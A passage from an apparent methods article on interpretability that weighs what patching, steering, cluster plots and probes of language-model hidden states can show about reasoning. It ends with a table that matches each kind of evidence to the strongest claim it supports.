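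| Direct answer, rotated to the average of its failed states | 9% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the task's average direction | 46% |

The 85% is striking, but the researchers needed the correct answers to build the directions. Each question had about 197 tokens of reasoning, so they tried nearly 200 patches per question at that layer and kept the ones that led to the right answer. If the answer is "True", the recovering states are those that make the model say "True", and their average may simply push it towards that word. This would explain why the failed states push accuracy down to 9% and why averaging over many questions with different answers doesn't help.

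This explanation fits some cases less well than others. On one arithmetic question, the rotated model wrote four short lines of working and answered correctly, although its ordinary chain of thought had ended in a wrong answer. However, only two layers follow the edit, so it may act largely by changing the first word, and some openings happen to lead to better working than others.

Both runs use the same question, so their intermediate values and final answers match, and the swap can't show which of the two the state carries. One test is to label states by whether they produce a particular wrong answer and build a direction from those labels. If that direction leads to the wrong answer about as reliably, the directions carry answers rather than solutions. For problems with known steps, patching from a different question would test an intermediate value directly, as in the two-step sum.

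### The best case for cluster plots

Cluster plots are still useful, mainly because they take little compute. A plot of a few hundred prompts needs only a few hundred runs of the model. Kudo and colleagues' map of Qwen2.5-7B has about 60 blocks of hidden states, so testing each on 2,000 problems takes around 120,000 edited runs for every predicted number. Mehrafarin and Konstas need about 200 patched runs per layer for a single question. Few researchers have the compute to do this without first having some idea of where to look.

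Plots are also useful before a researcher knows what to test, because the same plot can be coloured by many properties in turn, while a probe needs a label and a swap needs a named value. Hong and colleagues noticed that some questions fell between their two groups, and asked whether these needed both recall and reasoning. To check, they compared each question's position along the direction with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning it required, and found a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both, also fell near the boundary.

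Separation can also help researchers choose a layer. Gao and colleagues used 50 training examples to find where the two prompt types differed most in Qwen2.5-7B, and chose layers 11 to 20 before looking at test accuracy. Choosing the layers first avoids inflating the final result by trying every layer and reporting the best one. Separation is only a rough guide, though, because the best layers for probing and steering often differ.

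Some applications need only prediction. Sun and colleagues used late hidden states to predict whether a solution would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.65 from the number of steps alone. A warning system built on this signal could be useful even if the model never uses the signal. It would need testing on each new kind of question, because one version of the predictor had an AUROC of 0.87 on the original problems but only 0.64 on a general knowledge benchmark.

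### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports, using the value of B in a two-step sum as the example. In a paper, each claim should also name the model, layer, token position and type of problem.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Groups in a t-SNE or UMAP plot that persist across settings and don't appear in matched random data | "Problems with the same value of B tend to have neighbouring hidden states." |
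| A silhouette score in the full space that is clearly above the score for shuffled labels | "The hidden states group by the value of B, and this is how distinct the groups are." |
| A probe that works on new problems | "A linear probe can predict B from the hidden states." |
| A probe that also works on new sums and beats baselines that use only the text | "The hidden states make B easier to predict than the tested features of the text do." |
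| A probe that also works when other properties no longer coincide with B | "The separation reflects B and not the other properties we tested." |
| Erasing B does more harm than random edits of the same size, and the errors fit the loss of B | "The model uses B, or something closely tied to it, on these problems." |
| Steering raises accuracy more than random directions do | "Adding this direction improves accuracy on these problems." |
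| Patching a state produces the source problem's answer | "This state carries information that can lead the model to the source's answer." |
| Replacing B changes the answer to the one that follows from the new value, and other explanations predict different answers | "The model works out B and uses it to calculate A." |
| Erasing or replacing B has no effect, and the same method detects a property that the model is known to use | "We found no evidence that the model needs B on these problems." |
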